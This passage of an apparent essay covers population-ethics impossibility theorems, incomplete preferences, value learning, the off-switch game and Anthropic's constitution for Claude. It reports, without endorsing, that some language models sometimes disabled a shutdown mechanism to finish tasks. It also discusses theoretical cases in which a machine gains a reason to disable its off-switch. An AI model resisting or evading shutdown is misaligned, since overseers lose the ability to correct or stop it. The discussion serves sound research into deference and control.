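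The rule never makes a far-sighted agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The rule excludes X because X is worse than A. This would conflict with the agent's preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than A, and a far-sighted agent would not have given up A to choose between two worse options.

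*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns this idea into a formal rule. It builds on a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), where Bradley holds that rationality does not require complete preferences. An agent following Petersen's rule considers whole plans and picks an acceptable one that no other acceptable plan has previously beaten. Petersen proves that the agent avoids sure losses, both those its preferences would force on it and those they would merely permit, including when outcomes are uncertain.

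The drawback is that choices depend on history. If two machines both hold C but only one gave up A to get it, only that one has to refuse A−. This would be very odd as a claim about the value of populations, since A− and C are the same populations in both cases, but it seems acceptable as a rule for choosing, and an engineer could build it in. The rule requires a reliable record of past choices. If one official or program gives up A for C and another, unaware of this, gives up C for A−, the rule does not prevent the overall move from A to A−.

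### Whether the gaps last

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) consider an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences, since anchovy would need the same utility as both of the others. They argue that agents like this will tend to complete their preferences. If the agent has mushroom and accepts only trades it prefers, it will refuse anchovy, even if it could later trade anchovy for pepperoni. It would do better to commit beforehand to accepting both trades, and that commitment works like a new preference.

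Thornley answers that the machine does badly only because it considers one trade at a time. If it looks ahead, it can see that it can get A and take both trades without filling any gap in its preferences. If it does not look ahead, it never learns what it missed and has no reason to change. A far-sighted designer or training process might still fill the gaps of a short-sighted agent, but Thornley points out that this helps only if some series of offers are more likely than others. Suppose that in half of all cases choosing C leads later to an improved version of A, and in the other half choosing A leads later to an improved version of C. An agent that chooses A with probability p misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is, so it gains nothing from a fixed preference. Wentworth doubts that small examples like this resemble real environments, where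 an agent rarely knows which trades will come up.

Critics also observed that the rule seems to fill gaps in the agent's preferences. After giving up A for C, the agent refuses A−, so it now behaves as if C were better than A−. Thornley agrees, but expects preferences to become complete only after the agent has faced a very wide range of choices, which may never happen. Petersen argues that if the agent knows what choices may lie ahead, following through on a plan doesn't give it a new preference. A mule that can't compare hay with water may arbitrarily pick the hay, and anyone who sees it walking can predict where it will stop, but it still doesn't prefer hay. Unforeseen options may close some gaps, though Petersen proves a limit on how many.

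Wentworth replied that safety depends mainly on what the agent does after it has picked a plan. This seems right for Eckersley's purposes too. If a machine picks C arbitrarily and then works towards it for decades, it has settled the contested question in practice, even though its ranking still has the gap.

### Irrational preferences and trained machines

Gustafsson concludes that incomplete preferences are irrational, but a coherence argument has to show that capable machines won't have them. He thinks a single possible money pump is enough to establish irrationality, however unlikely anyone is to meet it, because rationality should not depend on luck. The likelihood matters a great deal, though, in predicting whether trained machines will have incomplete preferences, since training can correct only the losses that occur during training.

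Gaps may also be easier to lose than preferences. An agent normally has a reason to protect its preferences, because with different ones it would make choices it now considers worse. Thornley concedes that this reason does not obviously extend to gaps. If A and C are both acceptable to the agent now, it need not object to a change that would make it always choose C.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how coherent the preferences of 23 language models are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model pairs of these in varying order and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. A utility model fitted to the answers predicted choices better for larger language models. When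 questions allowed a free answer, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

That is good evidence of transitivity but little evidence of completeness, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report that two outcomes are incomparable. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness, but an even split of answers could reflect either indifference or incomparability. A better test would add A−, a slightly worse version of A. If a model split evenly between A and C, split evenly between A− and C, and always chose A over A−, that would suggest incomparability, because no single set of utilities fits all three results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) includes a "completeness index", but it measures the probability that a model's answer is one of the options offered.

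Later studies give a more mixed picture. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several model families on the four axioms of expected utility and found that models that reason before answering comply more often. Results on moral questions are weaker. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of vignettes each, varying the severity of the cases and the order of presentation. A model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in 36 of the 60 results. The model followed its ranking decisively, with at least nine choices in ten going the same way, in only eight. The most consistent model, GPT-5.2, fitted a single ranking in ten of its 12 sets, six of them decisively. These moral choices are closer to Eckersley's concern than choices about pet parrots are, and the models were far from having one stable ranking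 for them.

A principled gap differs from inconsistency, however, and models may handle real gaps poorly. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's partial preferences and asked questions that those preferences did not always settle. In several settings, the models almost never identified when no answer followed. When asked to compare two bundles of goods that the preferences left unranked, all four nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had 20. They seldom stated that this was an assumption. GPT-5.2 sometimes made the opposite mistake, classifying two items as incomparable when the stated preferences ranked them. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the results suggest that giving a machine a partial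 order does not ensure that it will treat unranked options as unranked.

Incomplete preferences are different from incoherent beliefs. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) reports that models' probability forecasts about stock returns were incoherent enough for someone betting against them to guarantee a profit. Such results concern what a model expects, and an agent with perfectly coherent expectations could still have incomplete preferences.

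Developers may nevertheless train for coherence on purpose. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes penalising a model in training whenever no single objective could explain its choices. Applied to populations, such a penalty would count the trades from A to C to A− as an error. It would therefore push the model to fill the gaps in its preferences that allowed them, but would not determine how. Andrews stresses that a coherent model may still have a terrible objective, and in this example a model could bring the penalty to zero by adopting either totalism or averagism.

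## AI that learns values or defers to people

A designer who does not want to choose between totalism and averagism could try to have the machine learn the answer from people. The best-known formal model of value learning is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. In the cooperative version, a person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The machine starts out uncertain about it and learns from the person's choices.

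As Eckersley points out in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, the theorems still apply to a complete ranking that a machine learns in this way. The people who supply the data have the same problem, because the adequacy conditions express their own judgements. A supervisor comparing the three populations in pairs may well choose A′∪B over A, C over A′∪B and A over C.

Value learning usually assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that the higher an option's utility, the more often they pick it. Suppose every supervisor makes all three of these choices every time. No set of utilities fits those choices, and the best fit under the usual model gives all three populations the same utility. The learned objective then treats three firm judgements as indifference, so a trivial cost saving could decide between A and C.

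Eckersley also worries that because the machine can observe only the choices of people alive now, the method may favour their interests over those of people who might exist later. That would settle part of population ethics before any learning began.

### Averaging over the three rankings

A value learner could instead remain uncertain about which theory is right, as in the uncertain ordering that gives totalism, geometrism and averagism a probability of one third each. Choosing the option more likely to be better in each pair produces a cycle, but maximising expected value does not. Eckersley does not work through the expected-value case, but the result follows from his model if each theory assigns numerical values to outcomes as well as ranking them.

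| Population | Totalism | Geometrism | Averagism | Mean score | Mean after rescaling each theory from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 586 | 90 | 525 | 0.66 |
| A′∪B | 1,900 | 596 | 1.9 | 833 | 0.64 |
| C | 2,000 | 20 | 2 | 674 | 0.33 |

With the raw scores, the machine ranks A′∪B first, C second and A last, which violates Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and Quality. If the designer rescales each theory so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, the machine ranks A first, A′∪B second and C last, which violates Dominance Addition and Non-Anti-Egalitarianism. Either way, the ranking is complete again but violates two conditions, although each of the averaged theories violates only one. The theories have no common scale, so the designer's choice of scale determines which conditions fail.

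The doubt may not affect what the machine does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if that function were the average of the candidates. The machine can learn what people choose by watching them, but if their choices form the cycle, more data will only confirm it.

Eckersley suggests other rules for acting on an uncertain ordering. A machine could choose at random among the options that are sufficiently likely to be best. Or it could take the option most likely to be best only if that option leads by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Each of the three populations comes first in one ranking, so none has a lead, and a machine following the second rule would always ask a person to choose.

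### A theorem about right and wrong choices

Asking a person would solve the problem if people could choose in a way the theorems did not affect. They may be able to, because the theorems described so far concern which populations are better, and someone can decide what to do without ranking outcomes. Whether a choice is permissible also depends on the alternatives. In an example from Parfit, a woman can either have a child with a mild disability or have no child, and both choices may be permissible. If she could also have the same child without the disability, it would arguably be wrong to have the child with the disability.

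Someone could therefore consistently hold that it is permissible to choose A′∪B over A, that one ought to choose C over A′∪B and A over C, and that one ought to choose A when all three are available.

In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, however, Arrhenius proves that the problem returns. He restates the conditions as claims about which choices are wrong in a given situation. Under Normative Egalitarian Dominance, it is wrong to choose a population if a perfectly equal population of the same size, with everyone better off, is available. He also requires that in every situation at least one available action is not wrong (Separate Satisfiability). We can now add to the example a fourth option, D, with 1,000 people at 3.

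1. Choosing C is wrong, because D has the same number of people and all of them are better off.
2. Choosing A′∪B is wrong. C is perfectly equal and has a higher average, so the normative version of Non-Anti-Egalitarianism implies that if C is wrong, A′∪B is too.
3. Choosing A is wrong. In A′∪B the ten best-off people do better than anyone in A and the others have lives worth living, so under Dominance Addition A is wrong if A′∪B is.
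4. Choosing D is wrong. Under Quality, if it is wrong to choose the excellent lives in A, it is also wrong to choose any population of lives barely worth living.

Every option is now wrong, which Separate Satisfiability rules out. So no separately satisfiable morality meets all four of the other conditions, which is the Normative Impossibility Theorem.

The third step is the easiest to doubt. A′∪B is wrong here only because other available options are better for its 990 worst-off people. Those people do not exist in A, so it is not obvious why the wrongness of A′∪B should count against choosing A. Arrhenius grants that the normative version of Dominance Addition may not be sensitive enough to context. He reports a similar theorem that replaces it with two conditions that are harder to deny. These are close to Weak Non-Sadism and General Non-Extreme Priority from his 2011 theorem.

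The remaining responses are to drop a condition, as people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion do, or to accept moral dilemmas, in which a person does wrong whatever they choose. Arrhenius finds moral dilemmas implausible, because it should at least be logically possible to avoid acting wrongly. The view that such cases lie beyond morality, so that none of the options is right or wrong, can't explain why it would clearly be wrong to choose a further option that gave everyone a very bad life.

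Arrhenius also proves a theorem about value that does not assume transitivity. He instead assumes Maximality, the condition that in any set of populations at least one is not worse than any other. The original three populations violate this condition, since each is worse than one of the others. The theorem holds even if the ranking of two populations depends on which other options are available, so it would still apply to a machine that ranked each set of options separately.

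### An argument that proves too much

These results create a difficulty for Eckersley because the normative theorem assumes nothing about utility functions or machines. If such a choice arises, a hospital's rulebook, an ethics committee and a doctor following her conscience must all violate one of the conditions or treat every option as wrong. If that disqualifies a utility function, it also disqualifies them, even though someone still has to make the choice.

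Eckersley accepts part of this. He applies his argument to rigid bureaucracies and concedes that a machine with an uncertain ordering will also sometimes violate the conditions, even if only by doing nothing. His best reply is that such a machine need not always sacrifice the same value. He compares this to how wise and cautious people respond to moral dilemmas.

Suppose a system has to choose among A, A′∪B and C 3,000 times. A totalist machine always chooses C, so it violates Quality 3,000 times. A machine that draws one of the three rankings at random each time violates Quality, Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and Dominance Addition about 1,000 times each. The total is the same, but no single value is violated every time. But this machine treats identical cases differently, which would be hard to defend to patients who lost the draw.

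A better reason to avoid a fixed objective is that people can correct a system that isn't fixed. If they object after the first hundred choices and can change the system, the other 2,900 can be made differently. This matters more for AI than for a single doctor, because many copies of a model can repeat the same mistake at once, while a doctor's mistaken principle affects only her own patients.

But this is a case for objectives that people can revise, not against utility functions. A government could review a totalist planning system every year and replace its objective, while another government could install a partial order that nobody was allowed to change. The important question is then whether a machine that pursues an objective would let people replace it.

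### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this question with a simple game. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. If the person allows every good action and stops every bad one, waiting is never worse for the robot than the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

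In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If the robot asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the average value in those cases is 30, so asking has an expected value of 18. A robot certain of the value would gain nothing by asking, and if it thought Alice might decide badly, it would have a reason to stop her from interfering. This gives some support to Eckersley's view that certainty makes powerful agents dangerous.

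The result depends heavily on how reliably Alice reports her preferences. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, changes the range to between −10 and 90, so that booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If the chance that Alice's answer misrepresents her preference is above about 1.2%, the robot does better by booking without asking. People often mislead others, and themselves, about what they want. Neth also observes that designers would have to give the robot the right initial beliefs about human preferences, which is presumably as hard as specifying the right objective, the task the game was supposed to spare them. He adds that agents with imprecise probabilities sometimes prefer not to receive free information, so a machine that represented its doubts in that way might have no incentive to ask.

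*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to cover any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the person and the machine each see only part of the situation, the machine may have a reason to disable the switch even if the person is perfectly rational. The machine can always defer if the person sees everything it sees, but this would seldom be true of a system that planned a country's births and incomes for decades. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves recognised that if the machine can get the information the person would provide from another source, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

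*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more optimistic. Some theorems suggest that useful agents will tend to interfere with their own shutdown, but they assume that an agent is indifferent to whether it has tried to evade an order. An agent that cared about respecting people's preferences would probably not be indifferent, because the order expresses a preference.

Experiments with language models show that deference can also fail in practice. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish the tasks. For most models, an instruction to allow the shutdown worked less well in the system prompt than in the user's message, even though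 the system prompt normally takes priority.

### Deferring to someone who is torn

Population ethics raises a problem that the hotel example does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person acts, at least approximately, on a utility function, but someone whose judgements about A, A′∪B and C form a cycle has no such function for these populations. If Alice were torn between going and staying at home and answered at random, asking her would be worth only 5 to the first robot, while booking at once would be worth 10. So the machine would have least reason to defer on the questions that Eckersley most wants it to leave to people.

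Benavoli and colleagues extend work in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) to prove a related result. A person choosing between options she cannot compare may choose differently on different occasions, and the robot will treat this as irrationality. They conclude that the robot's model of her must allow for incomplete preferences and explicitly represent uncertainty about what she wants. They also propose giving shutdown strict priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh an instruction to stop. The robot would then not have to work out each time whether obeying was worthwhile.

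Letting people answer "neither is better" would make the data more accurate, but it would not produce a decision. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Goodman argues that people should make such choices because there may be no existing preference for a machine to discover. He draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that when the existing reasons don't settle a choice, a person can create a new reason by committing to one option. On this view, a society that committed to a principle for dividing its health budget would be deciding what it stands for.

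This is a good reason for people to decide, but it does not make their decision consistent with all the conditions. A parliament that commits to C still rejects the judgement that A is better. An AI that defers leaves the dilemma to people who have the authority to settle it and will have to live with the result.

Deferring to people can also keep options open, though less reliably than the off-switch game suggests. In the game, switching off has a value of zero, but population choices have no such neutral option. If a system that allocates fertility treatment stops and waits for instructions, some children who would have been born will not be. Restoring funding later can help future patients, but not those who have become too old for treatment. Acting can be irreversible too, because nobody can reverse a birth. Waiting is most useful when the delay is short and the proposed action would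 be hard to undo.

### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences are the right target for AI. They argue that preferences depend on a person's values and reasons, and that people often construct them only when they have to choose. A system that learns only which option someone picked may therefore generalise badly. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role.

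A scheduling system for operating theatres would then need standards for urgency and fairness between patients, but not a ranking of all possible populations, so it would avoid most of the comparisons in the theorems. A national planning system could not avoid them so easily, and the people its decisions brought into existence could not take part in the negotiation.

For assistants with a wider scope, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest preferences that are complete only locally. The assistant would rank all outcomes within a given schedule of tasks but treat outcomes under different schedules as incomparable. It would therefore have no reliable tendency to steer people towards tasks it could do more easily. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

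Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, combines moral uncertainty with deference. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that the company trains its general-access models to have. They reject a fixed ethical framework and ask Claude to aim for calibrated uncertainty across moral theories and to take intuitions seriously as evidence even when no system accounts for them. This fits Eckersley's advice not to build in one contested answer, although they rely on judgement rather than the mathematical object he proposes.

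Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to generally put not undermining appropriate human oversight above its broader ethical principles, even when it is confident in its reasoning. They explain that training is imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken views without anyone having noticed, and people need to be able to correct it. Claude may disagree or decline to help, but it should not actively resist a legitimate instruction to stop. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it is supposed to accept correction without first calculating that the person is likely to be right. They acknowledge that training may not always achieve what they intend.

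The document also contains a few hard constraints, such as never assisting an attack with biological weapons. Askell and colleagues point out that Claude can always obey all of them at once, because they restrict only its own actions and refusing is always an option. The constraints therefore meet a requirement like Separate Satisfiability. Refusing to act does not guarantee that Arrhenius's conditions are met, because they apply to the populations that result from a choice, and refusing also results in some population.

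The drawback of this consistency is that the constraints can permit a worse outcome. Askell and colleagues accept, for example, that Claude should not undermine oversight even to prevent someone else from carrying out a biological attack. They also warn that refusal can conflict with Claude's other values and that too much caution has serious downsides.
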